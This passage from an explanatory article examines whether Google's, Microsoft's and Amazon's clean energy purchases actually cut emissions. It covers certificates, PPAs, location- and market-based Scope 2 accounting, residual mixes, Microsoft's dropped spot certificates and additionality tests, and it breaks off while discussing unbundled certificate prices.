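# Do AI companies' clean energy purchases cut emissions? Additionality, marginal emissions and the disclosure needed to check

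## How clean electricity is bought and counted

In corporate clean energy buying, a company pays for electricity from wind, solar, nuclear or other low-carbon plants and counts it against its own use. The companies that build and run AI systems are among the largest buyers, because data centres need a great deal of power. *Understanding Impacts of Data Centers on Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2024), a white paper from the Electric Power Research Institute, estimates that data centres used about 4% of US electricity in 2023 and could use between 4.6% and 9.1% in 2030. Google, Microsoft and Amazon say that they match all the electricity they use with renewable energy, yet their own accounts show rising emissions from the grids that serve them. Both can be true because of how grids work and how companies do their accounting.

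### Why nobody can trace grid electricity

A grid connects many power plants to many users through shared wires. Operators keep total generation equal to total use from moment to moment, and current spreads over the lines according to their electrical properties, regardless of contracts. A data centre that has signed a deal with a wind farm therefore draws on whatever plants are running, which on a still night may burn gas or coal. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises thinking of grid power as a mix and judging how clean it is at the point of generation, where a fossil plant emits carbon dioxide and a wind turbine does not.

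A company's claim to use clean power rests on a contract or a record, unless a wire runs directly from the plant to its site. The usual record is the energy attribute certificate, a tradable database entry showing that a stated source generated one megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity. A data centre drawing a steady 100 megawatts would therefore need 100 certificates to cover each hour of use. Americans call the certificate a renewable energy certificate (REC) and Europeans call it a guarantee of origin. A registry issues it to the generator, who may sell it with the electricity ("bundled") or separately ("unbundled"). To claim the clean power, a buyer retires the certificate, after which nobody can sell it again. Traders call electricity whose certificate has been sold separately "null" power, and whoever uses it has no right to describe it as renewable.

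These markets are large. NREL, a US government energy laboratory, estimated that 9.2 million American customers voluntarily bought about 315 million MWh of renewable power in 2024, equal to 8% of US retail electricity sales and 45% of the country's non-hydro renewable generation. In Europe, certificates covered 49% of electricity consumption in 2025, according to the Association of Issuing Bodies (AIB). Many US states also require utilities to buy a minimum share of renewable power, and utilities use certificates to prove they have complied. Voluntary purchases have to come on top of that minimum, or two parties would claim the same megawatt-hour.

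### What a company can buy

The options differ in who gets the money, for how long, and whether the buyer receives electricity, certificates or both.

| Way of buying | Who pays whom | What the buyer receives | Usual commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own generation, on-site or elsewhere | Buyer pays to build and maintain the plant | Power, and certificates if it keeps them | Life of the plant |
| Physical power purchase agreement (PPA) | Buyer pays the project a set price per MWh | Power, and certificates if the contract includes them | 10 to 20 years |
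| Virtual PPA | Buyer and project settle the gap between a fixed price and the market price | Usually certificates, no power | 10 to 20 years |
| Utility green tariff | Buyer pays the utility a special rate; the utility pays the project or owns it | Power and certificates | Often several years or more |
| Bundled retail product | Buyer pays its supplier a premium on the bill | Power and certificates | Short |
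| Unbundled certificates | Buyer pays a certificate seller, and its usual supplier for power | Certificates only | Short |

A company that owns a power plant does not always use its electricity. According to EPA's *Green Power Supply Options*, the plant may stand next to the building it serves or supply the owner's sites through the grid, or the owner may sell the power to others and keep the certificates.

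In a physical PPA, the seller typically builds, owns and runs the plant and bears the operating risks, and the buyer takes legal ownership of the electricity. According to EPA's *Physical PPA*, companies other than utilities can generally sign one only where customers may choose their electricity supplier, and the plant and the buyer must be in the same power market.

A virtual PPA avoids both limits because no electricity changes hands between the parties. EPA's *Financial PPA* gives an example with a fixed price, the "strike price", of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $100 per MWh. The project sells its power into the wholesale market. If the market pays $70, the buyer pays the project the other $30. If the market pays $120, the project pays the buyer the extra $20. The project receives $100 either way, and a developer needs that certainty to borrow money for construction. The buyer still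 pays its local utility for the power it uses. It may make or lose money on the contract over the years, so the cost to the buyer can be well below the headline value of the deal, or even negative.

Neither kind of PPA guarantees that the buyer gets the certificates. EPA notes that in many physical PPAs, the project's owner sells the certificates to utilities that need them to meet a state requirement. Some sellers keep them for the first few years, when they may fetch more, and give the buyer the later ones. Others sell the project's certificates at a high price and give the buyer cheaper ones from a different plant, a practice known as REC arbitrage. A company may therefore sign a contract with a new solar farm but base its renewable claim on certificates from elsewhere. An outsider cannot tell from the contract's announcement which of these happened.

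In much of the US, a local utility has a monopoly and a state commission sets its prices, so customers there cannot sign an ordinary physical PPA. Some can instead buy clean electricity through the utility under a green tariff. The most common textbook form is the "sleeved" PPA, in which the utility signs with a generator and passes the terms through to one customer. According to the Clean Energy Buyers Association's *Intro to Green Tariff Options* (2022), the customer pays the utility a contracted rate for power and certificates, the utility passes that money to the generator, and the customer also covers the transaction costs so that other ratepayers do not. EPA's *Utility Green Tariffs* counts 62 green tariff programmes, approved or awaiting approval, across 30 states in October 2023. In one early arrangement, Nevada's commission approved an agreement in December 2020 to supply a Google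 data centre in Henderson. EPRI says the utility agreed to provide 350 megawatts of solar capacity with up to 280 megawatts of batteries. The price, the contract length and the way the batteries follow Google's consumption are confidential.

Unbundled certificates are the easiest option for a buyer, which keeps its existing electricity supply and pays a broker or generator for the certificates alone, usually without a long commitment to any particular project. In the US, the certificates can come from almost anywhere in the country. EPA estimates that 22% of non-residential consumers have access to no other green supply. But a developer can borrow much less against this kind of revenue than against a twenty-year fixed price, which is one reason critics of corporate claims focus on unbundled certificates.

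### Scopes 1, 2 and 3

Most companies report their emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of standards from the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. It sorts emissions into three scopes by how the company is connected to them.

Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls. At a data centre, these are mostly exhaust from backup generators and refrigerant leaks from cooling equipment, though a site with its own gas turbines would emit far more. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, heat, steam or cooling that the company buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions along the chain of suppliers and customers, including those from making servers and chips, producing steel and concrete for the building, moving goods, and operating some leased facilities.

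The same tonne of carbon dioxide can appear in several companies' inventories. When a gas plant burns fuel to supply a data centre, the emissions count as Scope 1 for the plant's owner and Scope 2 for the data centre's operator. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol allows this overlap by design, because both companies have some influence over the emissions. Adding up corporate reports therefore doesn't give a national total.

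### Two figures for the same electricity

Since 2015 the Protocol's *Scope 2 Guidance* has required companies to report two Scope 2 figures wherever a market in clean power contracts or certificates exists. (The Protocol's governing bodies are now revising those rules.)

The location-based method multiplies electricity use by the average emission rate of the local grid. In the US, the rates usually come from eGRID, an EPA database. In an EPRI example using 2022 averages, a data centre that uses 1,000 MWh is assigned 283 tonnes of carbon dioxide in the Virginia and North Carolina region and 226 tonnes in California. Whatever contracts a company signs, its figure falls only if the local grid gets cleaner or the company uses less electricity.

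The market-based method goes by contract. Each megawatt-hour that a valid certificate covers takes the emission rate of the plant that generated it, which for wind or solar is zero, and some other rate has to apply to the rest. Suppose a company uses 100 MWh in a year on a grid that averages 0.4 tonnes per MWh, and holds certificates for 80 MWh of wind power:

- Location-based: 100 × 0.4 = 40 tonnes.
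- Market-based, with the grid average for the uncovered part: (80 × 0) + (20 × 0.4) = 8 tonnes.

With 100 certificates, the second figure would be zero and the first would still be 40. The company could then announce that it had matched all its electricity with renewable energy.

### The residual mix and double counting

The 8-tonne figure counts some clean power twice, because it applies the grid average of 0.4 to uncovered electricity. That average already includes wind and solar power that certificate holders have claimed. The remedy is to use the residual mix, which is the emission rate of the electricity left on a grid after all claimed clean power is taken out.

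In this example, the whole grid generates 1,000 MWh, half from plants with no emissions and half from fossil plants that emit 0.8 tonnes per MWh. Total emissions are 400 tonnes, an average of 0.4 tonnes per MWh. Customers, including the company, hold certificates for 300 of the 500 clean megawatt-hours. The correction assigns all 400 tonnes to the other 700 MWh, or 0.57 tonnes per MWh (400 ÷ 700). This raises the emissions counted for the company's 20 uncovered megawatt-hours from 8 tonnes to 11.4.

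The correction looks small for one company that covers most of its use, but it matters more across the grid. If every user applied the grid average to its uncovered electricity, the market-based reports would add up to 700 × 0.4 = 280 tonnes, leaving 120 tonnes of the grid's emissions unreported. If customers claimed all 500 clean megawatt-hours, the residual rate would rise to 400 ÷ 500 = 0.8, twice the grid average.

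The *Scope 2 Guidance* calls for the residual mix where one exists and otherwise allows the grid average. By a rough calculation from the NREL estimate, removing the 8% of US sales that voluntary buyers claimed would leave the remaining power with an average emissions rate about 9% above the grid average. The difference would be larger in regions where buyers have claimed a larger share of the power. Also removing the clean power that utilities claim under state law would raise the rate further.

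Europe has calculated residual mixes for years. AIB's *European Residual Mix* describes their purpose as preventing two parties from counting the same electricity. Norway generates nearly all its electricity from hydropower but exports many of its guarantees of origin, so the remaining electricity must be assigned another origin. AIB (2026) uses unclaimed attributes from countries that import more certificates than they export, including Germany and the Netherlands. For 2025, this common pool was 66.9% fossil and carried 468 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour (0.468 tonnes per MWh). A Norwegian factory without certificates therefore reports part of the emissions of power plants abroad in its market-based account, while its location-based account still reflects a hydropower grid. The market-based account is correct as bookkeeping because buyers in countries such as Germany have bought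 the claim to the Norwegian hydropower.

### Dividing emissions and changing them

Both Scope 2 methods are forms of attributional accounting, which divides the emissions that occurred among those held responsible. Consequential accounting estimates how a decision changes total emissions compared with what would have happened otherwise (the counterfactual). An inventory can be correct under its rules without showing whether a purchase lowered emissions.

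The example grid shows how far apart the two can be. Before our company buys anything, other customers hold 220 certificates, and the residual rate is 400 ÷ 780 = 0.51. The company then gets its 80 certificates in one of two ways. It may buy them from an old hydroelectric dam on the same grid that would have run regardless. Or it may sign a PPA for a wind farm that no one would have built without the contract, and whose 80 MWh replace 80 MWh of fossil generation. All figures are in tonnes, market-based, with the residual mix:

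| | Company reports | All other users report | Actual emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purchase | 51.3 | 348.7 | 400 |
| Certificates from the old dam | 11.4 | 388.6 | 400 |
| PPA with the new wind farm | 9.6 | 326.4 | 336 |

Buying from the dam lowers the company's reported emissions by 40 tonnes and raises everyone else's by 40, so total emissions do not change. Buying from the wind farm cuts total emissions by 64 tonnes. Yet the company reports nearly the same figure in both cases, and a reader who sees 11.4 or 9.6 in a sustainability report could not tell which purchase the company had made.

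The location-based figure is no better guide. It would stay at 40 tonnes after the purchase from the dam, which happens to be right. It would fall to 33.6 tonnes after the wind farm, because the company shares the grid's cleaner average with every other user. If the wind farm were on a different grid, the company's location-based figure would not change, although emissions might fall by as much or more.

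Carbon offsets are sometimes confused with certificates. An offset is measured in tonnes, and its issuer has to estimate a reduction against a baseline, which makes it a consequential claim whether or not the estimate is sound. A certificate is measured in megawatt-hours and records only that a certain plant generated them. Under the Protocol, companies cannot subtract offsets from Scope 2 and must report any offsets separately. EPA's wording can blur the distinction, as when its page on virtual PPAs says certificates give the holder exclusive rights to claim "associated reductions in Scope 2 emissions", which is true of the holder's inventory. EPA is more careful about grid emissions, saying that certificate owners have the sole claim to the emission attributes of the generation but generally no unique claim to its effects on the regional grid.

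## What AI companies claim and what their own accounts show

Google, Microsoft and Amazon all say they matched 100% of their latest year's electricity use with renewable energy. Google's chief sustainability officer says it has done so for nine years in a row (Brandt, 2026, *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*), and Amazon says it has for three. Microsoft's president and its chief sustainability officer make the claim for the fiscal year that ended in June 2025 (Smith and Nakagawa, 2026, *Responsibly building the AI future*).

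A company with a valid wind or solar certificate for every megawatt-hour it uses would report zero market-based emissions from electricity, but all three companies report millions of tonnes.

| Company | Year | Electricity used | Scope 2, location-based | Scope 2, market-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Calendar 2025 | 43.6 TWh | 15.15 Mt | 2.82 Mt |
| Microsoft | July 2024 to June 2025 | 37.0 TWh | 12.03 Mt | 2.71 Mt |
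| Amazon | Calendar 2025 | No total in its data tables | 21.82 Mt | 3.74 Mt |

A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a million megawatt-hours, and Mt stands for a million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The emissions figures for Google and Amazon come from schedules that the accounting firm Ernst & Young reviewed in two reports, both titled *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*, one on Alphabet, Google's parent company, and the other on Amazon. Google's electricity use is from New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* (2026), and Microsoft's figures are from its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026).

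Each company's market-based figure is about four-fifths below its location-based one. Together the three companies report location-based emissions of 49 Mt and market-based emissions of 9.3 Mt. Amazon gives its market-based figure in its main emissions table and its location-based figure in a footnote to the reviewed schedule. It doesn't report its total electricity use, but the other two companies' location-based emissions, which work out at 0.32 and 0.35 tonnes per MWh, can be used for a rough estimate. If the grids Amazon uses are about as clean, it used roughly 60 to 70 TWh, more than either of the others.

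The figures in the market-based column are not fully comparable, because the companies differ in how they account for electricity that their clean energy purchases don't cover. For the US, Ernst & Young lists Amazon's source as a residual mix from Green-e, a programme that certifies voluntary green power sales. This mix excludes only the sales Green-e has certified, because no complete residual mix exists for the country. Microsoft and Alphabet use a residual mix in Europe and mostly grid averages elsewhere. Alphabet acknowledges that using grid averages may count some clean power twice.

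### How a company gets to 100%

The percentage in the headline does not come from the Scope 2 calculation. Each company has its own formula, and all three formulas have the same structure:

(renewable electricity bought or generated + renewable share of the local grids) ÷ electricity used

The second term makes 100% easier to reach. Suppose a company uses 100 MWh on a grid that gets a third of its power from wind, solar and hydro. The company can claim that third without buying anything, so it reaches 100% by buying 67 MWh. In its market-based account, however, the other 33 MWh have no certificates, so the company applies the grid's average or residual emission rate to them and reports emissions from electricity that its 100% claim counts as renewable.

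Microsoft used 37.03 TWh of electricity in fiscal 2025. It matched 34.53 TWh of that, or 93%, with power purchase agreements and smaller amounts from its own sites and other long-term purchases. The remaining 2.5 TWh came from what Microsoft calls the grid mix. In a footnote, Smith and Nakagawa say contracted projects made up more than 90% of the renewable energy counted towards Microsoft's target.

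There is a case for counting the grid share. Microsoft describes its target as long-term contracts for all the "carbon-emitting" electricity it uses, which leaves out power that is already clean. Customers also pay for their utility's wind and solar farms through ordinary rates. Microsoft counts the grid share only in regions where a utility or government retires certificates on behalf of all customers, or where nobody can make a separate claim to the power, and it claims none where it has no data. These conditions guard against the double counting described earlier. Amazon and Alphabet mention no similar conditions in their formulas.

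The objection to counting renewable electricity already in the grid is that the company has done little or nothing to bring it about. Microsoft's definition describes the renewable part of the grid mix as "outside of the control or influence of Microsoft". A company's renewable percentage could rise because a state tightened its renewable energy law. Brandt writes that Google matched its consumption "with renewable energy purchases", which hides the fact that the formula in Alphabet's reviewed schedule also includes renewable electricity already in the grid.

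Geography accounts for more of the difference between the headline percentage and the emissions inventory. In its 2023 environmental report, Google said it calculated the percentage on a global basis, using a custom method that counted all the renewable energy it bought, regardless of the market where the electricity was used. A wind farm in Oklahoma could therefore help to match the electricity used by a data centre in Taiwan. Scope 2 rules do not allow this, because a certificate has to come from the same market as the consumption it covers.

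Google's clean energy purchases lower its reported emissions by 93% in North America, from 11.67 Mt to 0.78 Mt, but by only 16% in Asia-Pacific, from 2.25 Mt to 1.88 Mt. As a result, Asia-Pacific accounts for two-thirds of Google's market-based emissions, though it accounts for only 15% of the company's location-based emissions.

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, tries to buy renewable electricity on the grids where it uses power, but it too may buy certificates or similar claims from elsewhere when it judges local purchases infeasible. Amazon does not publish the share it buys this way. Its project list suggests that buying locally is harder in parts of Asia. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Malaysia together have less than 0.4 of the portfolio's 41.7 gigawatts, while the US has 25.6.

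### Microsoft gives up short-term certificates

Microsoft provides the clearest evidence of how much purchases can change a Scope 2 figure, because it stopped making some of them. Until February 2025, it bought what it calls spot certificates, which were unbundled certificates from projects already running, bought outside any utility contract and delivered in full within two years of signing. It then ended the programme and removed the certificates from its accounts for the whole of fiscal 2025.

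| Fiscal year | Electricity used | Long-term contracts plus grid share | Location-based | Market-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 18.2 TWh | 62% | 6.38 Mt | 0.29 Mt |
| 2023 | 23.6 TWh | 59% | 8.08 Mt | 0.39 Mt |
| 2024 | 29.8 TWh | 78% | 9.96 Mt | 0.26 Mt |
| 2025 | 37.0 TWh | 100% | 12.03 Mt | 2.71 Mt |

In a single year, market-based emissions rose more than tenfold, while location-based emissions rose 21%, slightly less than electricity use. The market-based figure rose so much because the number of certificates in the calculation changed, not because of a comparable change on the grid.

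From fiscal 2022 to 2024, Microsoft's matched renewable electricity equalled its consumption to the last megawatt-hour. But in 2024, long-term contracts and the grid share together covered only 78% of consumption, so spot certificates must have covered at least the other 22%, or about 6.6 TWh. The grids Microsoft used emitted an average of 0.33 tonnes per MWh that year, so without the spot certificates it would have reported at least 2 Mt more, or roughly 2.5 Mt instead of 0.26 Mt. By this rough estimate, the 2.71 Mt of fiscal 2025 was only modestly higher than the 2024 figure would have been without those certificates.

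Smith and Nakagawa describe the certificates as "non-additional", meaning that the projects would have generated the same power without Microsoft's money. They say the company now prefers to invest in new generation, and they accept that its reported emissions will be higher in the near term.

The fact sheet offers some support for that account. Microsoft's long-term supply rose from at most 23.4 TWh in fiscal 2024 to 34.5 TWh in 2025, an increase of at least 11 TWh, while its consumption grew by 7.2 TWh. The company added this supply in the same year that it dropped the cheap certificates, even though its market-based figure got worse.

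Two details in Microsoft's definitions weaken the conclusion. "Spot" refers to the length and type of the contract, so a company could buy unbundled certificates from an old dam under a five-year agreement and still count them as long-term supply. Smith and Nakagawa write that the contracts are generally for new projects where Microsoft's involvement is critical, but Microsoft publishes no list of contracts and volumes alongside the total. The criteria also allow certificates from a PPA to be "retained or replaced", so REC arbitrage would still qualify.

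In fiscal 2025, the year its target was due, the company also changed how it calculates the grid share, and it describes the new method as more precise. The change may explain some of the rise from 78% to 100%, but it cannot explain most of it, given the growth in contracts.

Nearly all the market-based emissions that appeared in fiscal 2025 were outside North America:

| Region | Electricity used, 2025 | Location-based, 2025 | Market-based, 2024 | Market-based, 2025 |
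|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 20.9 TWh | 6,274,000 t | 1,325 t | 1,232 t |
| Europe, Middle East, Africa | 10.0 TWh | 2,535,000 t | 25,052 t | 623,832 t |
| Asia | 5.5 TWh | 3,140,000 t | 232,566 t | 2,048,573 t |
| Latin America | 0.7 TWh | 81,000 t | 147 t | 33,791 t |

Asia accounts for 15% of the electricity and 76% of the market-based emissions. North America accounts for more than half of the electricity but only 0.05% of those emissions, or 1,232 tonnes. An average American grid emits that much in supplying a few thousand MWh.

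The market-based figure has little to do with emissions from nearby power plants. Microsoft's data centres around Boydton, Virginia, for example, used 3.1 TWh in fiscal 2025. At EPRI's 2022 average emission rate for the Virginia and North Carolina region, generating that much electricity would emit about 880,000 tonnes, some 700 times the market-based total Microsoft reports for all of North America. Both figures can be correct under the rules, but neither shows whether Microsoft's contracts cut emissions elsewhere on the American grid by as much as Boydton caused.

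### An emission rate higher than coal's

Microsoft's published methods do not explain a discrepancy in its totals. By its own count, 2.5 TWh of its electricity had no matching purchase in fiscal 2025. Matched electricity is counted as having zero emissions, so the 2.71 Mt of emissions should come almost entirely from those 2.5 TWh. That would be 1.09 tonnes per MWh. A typical coal plant emits about one tonne per MWh, and almost no grid averages that much.

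Microsoft applies ordinary emission rates to electricity not covered by its clean energy purchases. It uses the residual mix published by AIB in European countries and the grid average elsewhere. Across its Asian sites, the grid average works out at 0.57 tonnes per MWh.

The figure of 2.5 TWh for Microsoft's uncovered electricity worldwide seems too small. At that rate of 0.57 tonnes per MWh, its 2.05 Mt of emissions in Asia imply 3.6 TWh of uncovered electricity there, about two-thirds of what it used in the region. The uncovered sites may be on the dirtiest grids. But even at 0.8 tonnes per MWh, a rate for a grid that runs mostly on coal, the Asian emissions imply 2.6 TWh. That is more than the worldwide figure, before counting the electricity behind Europe's 0.62 Mt.

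The most likely explanation is that some of the 34.5 TWh of matched electricity did not lower Scope 2 emissions in the places where Microsoft used power. A company can buy more clean electricity than it uses in one market and less in another. A surplus in North America still adds to the global total of matched electricity, but it cannot push emissions there below zero, and its certificates cannot cover a data centre in Asia. A North American surplus of about 3 TWh would roughly close the gap. This explanation is consistent with a footnote that defines matched electricity as electricity counted for Microsoft's renewable targets "or" for market-based accounting, but it is an inference that Microsoft does not confirm.

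An outsider could settle the matter if the regional table also showed matched electricity by region, but Microsoft does not publish those figures. This year it added a list of electricity use by metropolitan area, which its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) presents as an expansion of transparency. The list makes calculations like the one for Boydton possible, but it covers only data centres that Microsoft owns. Its Asia-Pacific sites add up to 0.7 TWh, compared with the 5.5 TWh that Microsoft used in Asia. Outsiders cannot tell which grids supplied most of the rest.

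If the inference is right, Microsoft's "100% matched" claim was true of its worldwide total in a year when it had no valid clean energy purchases for most of the electricity it used in Asia.

### What the companies buy and why they say emissions are rising

All three companies emphasise the capacity they have signed for. Brandt reports that Google signed agreements for more than 12 gigawatts of new clean energy in 2025 and nearly 35 since 2010. Those totals include projects that are not yet running, agreements under which Google receives certificates, and agreements for energy storage, which does not generate electricity.

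Amazon reports 712 clean energy projects with a total capacity of 42 gigawatts. Of these, 337 are rooftop solar systems on its own warehouses and shops, which together make up 42 megawatts, a thousandth of the total. The rest of the capacity comes from 264 solar farms, 109 wind farms and two nuclear projects. Amazon puts the portfolio's output at 131 TWh a year, perhaps twice what the company uses. But some projects are still in development or under construction, and 131 TWh is about what the full 42 gigawatts would generate if all of it were running, so the figure is not a measure of the clean power generated in 2025.

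Trellis, a trade publication, reports that Google began using granular certificates, which record the hour of generation, in 2025. According to Alphabet's reviewed schedule, some come from its long-term agreements and others from the marketplace, but the schedule does not give the volume bought on the marketplace. Google thus began to count certificates bought on the market in the same year that Microsoft stopped buying its short-term ones. Granular certificates record more precisely when the power was generated, but the hourly stamp does not show that the purchase caused anyone to build a plant.

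Google and Microsoft give similar reasons for their rising emissions. Google's electricity demand rose 37% in 2025, after a 27% increase the year before, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Brandt writes that Google is building AI infrastructure faster than the grid is getting cleaner, and says new clean power is held back by long waits for grid connections, fragmented markets, supply chain delays and regulation. Smith and Nakagawa name the expansion of data centres and the end of certificate purchases as the main causes of a 25% rise in Microsoft's total emissions. Scope 2 emissions account for three-fifths of that rise, mostly because Microsoft stopped buying the certificates.

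Amazon's market-based Scope 2 emissions rose 34% in 2025, from 2.80 to 3.74 Mt. The company attributes the increase to data centres, electric delivery vehicles and the electrification of its buildings. Trellis points out that Amazon does not report emissions for its cloud business separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

Purchased electricity accounts for only part of the growth in emissions. Emissions from capital goods, the Scope 3 category that covers most new buildings and servers, rose 44% at Microsoft, to 9.0 Mt, and 43% at Amazon, to 17.0 Mt. Google's supply chain emissions, which certificates for its own electricity do not reduce, rose 25%. Brandt attributes the rise to the scale of construction and to Asian suppliers on grids short of clean power.

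Google is the only one of the three whose market-based emissions from electricity fell in its latest year, by 3% according to Axios. Its accounts do not support Brandt's broad conclusion that the 2% fall in its operational emissions, which combine Scope 1 and market-based Scope 2, proves a company can "decouple" growth from its carbon footprint. They show that Google's purchases, as the market-based method counts them, grew at least as fast as its consumption. Its location-based emissions could have fallen too only if the average emission rate of the grids it uses had dropped by more than a quarter in one year. Its total footprint rose 18%, the largest annual increase it has reported. Google and Microsoft also publish estimates of the emissions they have avoided, which depend on an assumed scenario without their purchases and other measures.

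Amazon says it is "decoupling growth from emissions" because its emissions per dollar of revenue have fallen 38% since 2019. Over the same period, its total emissions grew from 51.2 to 80.9 Mt, and in 2025 its emissions per dollar of revenue rose 3%.

### Changes in the goals

As the 100% claims became routine, the companies began to change their goals. Google announced in 2020 that it wanted to run on carbon-free energy around the clock by 2030, which is much harder than buying enough clean energy to match its electricity use over a year. ESG Dive reports that Google's carbon-free share barely changed in 2025 from 66% in 2024. Brandt now writes that this goal and Google's net-zero target are "moonshots" that were "intentionally aspirational" from the start, and that reaching them is getting harder. She does not withdraw either one, but calling them aspirational makes it easier for Google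 to excuse missing them.

Google also measures progress using its own "ambition-based" footprint, which leaves out parts of Scope 3 and counts reductions from certificates and similar instruments that the Greenhouse Gas Protocol does not recognise. Its 2025 emissions are about 14 Mt by this measure, while the figures in Alphabet's reviewed schedule, which follow the Protocol, add up to 18.8 Mt. Microsoft also uses its own criteria, but the gap is smaller, with 20.3 Mt under what it calls management's criteria and 21.1 Mt under the Protocol.

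Amazon and Microsoft are also switching from the term "renewable" to "carbon-free". Amazon had promised to match all its electricity with renewable energy by 2025, and says that in future it will report the percentage of carbon-free energy used to power its operations. Both companies' definitions include nuclear power, and Amazon has a contract for 1,900 megawatts of it from Talen Energy until 2042. Microsoft's definition also includes fossil plants that capture all their carbon dioxide, and batteries charged with carbon-free electricity. The wider term makes sense as a description of what lowers emissions, since a nuclear plant emits no carbon dioxide as it runs and can supply a data centre on a windless night, but it makes future percentages hard to compare with past ones.

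Microsoft no longer claims to be carbon neutral each year, and it no longer reports a renewable electricity percentage that counts spot certificates. The fact sheet says the company "discontinued" buying those certificates, but Smith and Nakagawa describe "pausing" their use, which leaves open whether Microsoft might use them again.

Microsoft's main goal is still to be carbon negative by 2030, removing more carbon dioxide from the air than it emits. It planned to cut its Scope 1 and market-based Scope 2 emissions to near zero, partly by reaching 100% direct renewable electricity by 2025. Microsoft reports that it met that electricity target. In the same year, its Scope 1 and market-based Scope 2 emissions came to 2.9 Mt, five times their level in 2020, when spot certificates still counted.

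## Additionality: would the clean power exist without the purchase?

Microsoft called the certificates it gave up "non-additional". A purchase of clean power is additional if the generation would not have happened without it. That is a claim about cause, and it compares the actual world with a counterfactual one in which the company did not buy:

additional generation = clean generation with the purchase − clean generation without it

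Meters record what plants generate after the purchase, but someone has to estimate what they would have generated without it. Both figures cover every plant on the grid, including those outside the contract, because a deal that gets one solar farm built may stop a developer from building another.

A purchase can be partly additional. Suppose a company signs a 20-year contract with a wind farm that will generate 300,000 MWh a year, and that without the contract the developer would have found another buyer and opened the farm three years later. The company can claim 6 million MWh over the 20 years, but its purchase added only the first three years' output, which is 900,000 MWh, or 15% of the claim.

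Some companies say their purchases cause new clean power to be built. In 2024 a spokesperson for Meta, Facebook's owner, told Bloomberg that most of the company's renewable energy efforts went to projects that "would not have otherwise been built" (*Big Tech Companies Are Obscuring AI's Real Carbon Footprint*, 2024). Latitude Media, an energy news site, reports that some in the industry use "additional" more loosely, for a project that came online within a certain period before or after the investment.

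Matthew Brander, a professor of carbon accounting at the University of Edinburgh, distinguishes additionality from causality (Brander, 2025). A purchase can cause a plant to be built even if another buyer would otherwise have stepped in, but it is additional only if the plant would not have been built without it. Brander thinks causality is enough to justify using the plant's emission rate in a company's Scope 2 inventory. It is not enough to show that the purchase cut emissions, because if another buyer would have paid for the same plant, emissions would have been the same without the purchase.

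### Tests that stand in for the counterfactual

Nobody can observe what would have been built without the purchase, so companies and standard-setters instead check whether the plant is new, whether the buyer signed before construction, whether the output exceeds what the law requires, or whether the project needed the revenue. A purchase can meet all four criteria without adding any clean power.

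Suppose a developer has land, permits and a grid connection for a 100-megawatt solar farm, and banks will lend once it has a long-term contract to sell the power. A data centre company and an electricity retailer both offer one, and the company wins by bidding 50 cents more per MWh. The retailer, which has already met its legal quota, goes back to buying ordinary power. The farm is new, the company signed before construction, no law required the output, and the developer could not have borrowed without a contract. But if the company had not bid, the retailer would have signed and the farm would have opened in the same month.

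There are also simpler reasons why each fact may not show that a plant depended on a company's purchase. Utilities build some new plants because state laws require them to. A company may sign before construction begins but after the developer has decided to go ahead. For example, it may buy the last tenth of the output after a utility has contracted for the rest. A plant that no law requires may still pay for itself with tax credits and power sales. And a project that needs revenue from a long contract may be able to get it from another buyer.

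The tests can also reject purchases that do add clean power. For example, a contract that keeps an old plant from closing preserves all its output, but fails any test that requires the plant to be new.

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol asked the public about nine such tests in a consultation that ended in January 2026. Its summary, the GHG Protocol's *Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts* (2026), gives the share of respondents who would make each test mandatory and the share who thought it feasible. These are five of the nine:

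| Test | What it checks | Would require it | Think it feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory | No law already mandates the project | 64% | 82% |
| Timing | The contract came before the final decision to invest | 49% | 74% |
| Contract length | The buyer committed for a minimum term, often 5 to 10 years or more | 24% | 48% |
| Financial analysis | The buyer's money made the project viable or closed a funding gap | 17% | 45% |
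| Positive list | The project or contract is of a pre-approved type | 17% | 59% |

Financial analysis comes closest to testing whether a project would exist without the purchase. Respondents regarded it as one of the strongest tests, but few would require it. They objected that it depends on subjective assumptions and on figures developers keep confidential. The regulatory and timing tests are popular largely because an auditor can check them against a statute and a date, and the solar farm above would pass both. Of the 185 respondents, about a third were companies and more than half were American, so the results reflect what interested parties would accept, which may differ from what works.

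Brander replies that an accredited auditor could check a project's finances without publishing them, as auditors have already done for thousands of carbon offset projects. But some respondents cited the offset market as a warning, because sellers there overstated their claims and used baselines that critics disputed.

Many proposed a compromise in which stronger claims would face stricter tests. A company that says it "supports renewable energy" would need to pass only light tests, while one that says its purchases avoided a stated number of tonnes of emissions would need to pass the fuller set. Some suggested calling a plant "purchaser-caused" if the buyer covers 70% to 80% of the financing or signs a contract of at least ten years. Thresholds like these measure how much a buyer contributed, but they don't show whether the plant would have been built anyway. The buyer of the solar farm's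 entire output would pass even though the retailer was waiting to buy that power.

### The argument against unbundled certificates

The case against unbundled certificates has three premises: they sell at low prices, they bring in a small and uncertain share of a plant's revenue, and existing plants can supply more of them than buyers want. If all three are true, investors have no reason to count on certificate income when deciding whether to build, and an extra purchase doesn't raise the price enough to change that decision.

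O'Shaughnessy (2025), in *Impacts of Voluntary Renewable Energy Demand on Deployment*, a report for EPA's Green Power Partnership, compiled benchmark prices. For much of the 2010s, a national US certificate cost between $0.50 and $1.50. The price passed $2 in 2021 and at times passed $4 in 2022. It then fell, but in 2024 it was still above its pre-2021 level. A wind farm generating 300,000 MWh a year would earn $300,000 from selling all its certificates at $1 each, or $1.2 million at $4.

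O'Shaughnessy compares these prices with what wind farms earn from selling power under long contracts. Certificates were worth 2% to 5% of that revenue until 2020, and 10% to 15% in later years. The second premise was therefore stronger when most of the research was done than it is now, at least on the size of certificate revenue, though the uncertainty of that revenue matters as much as its size.

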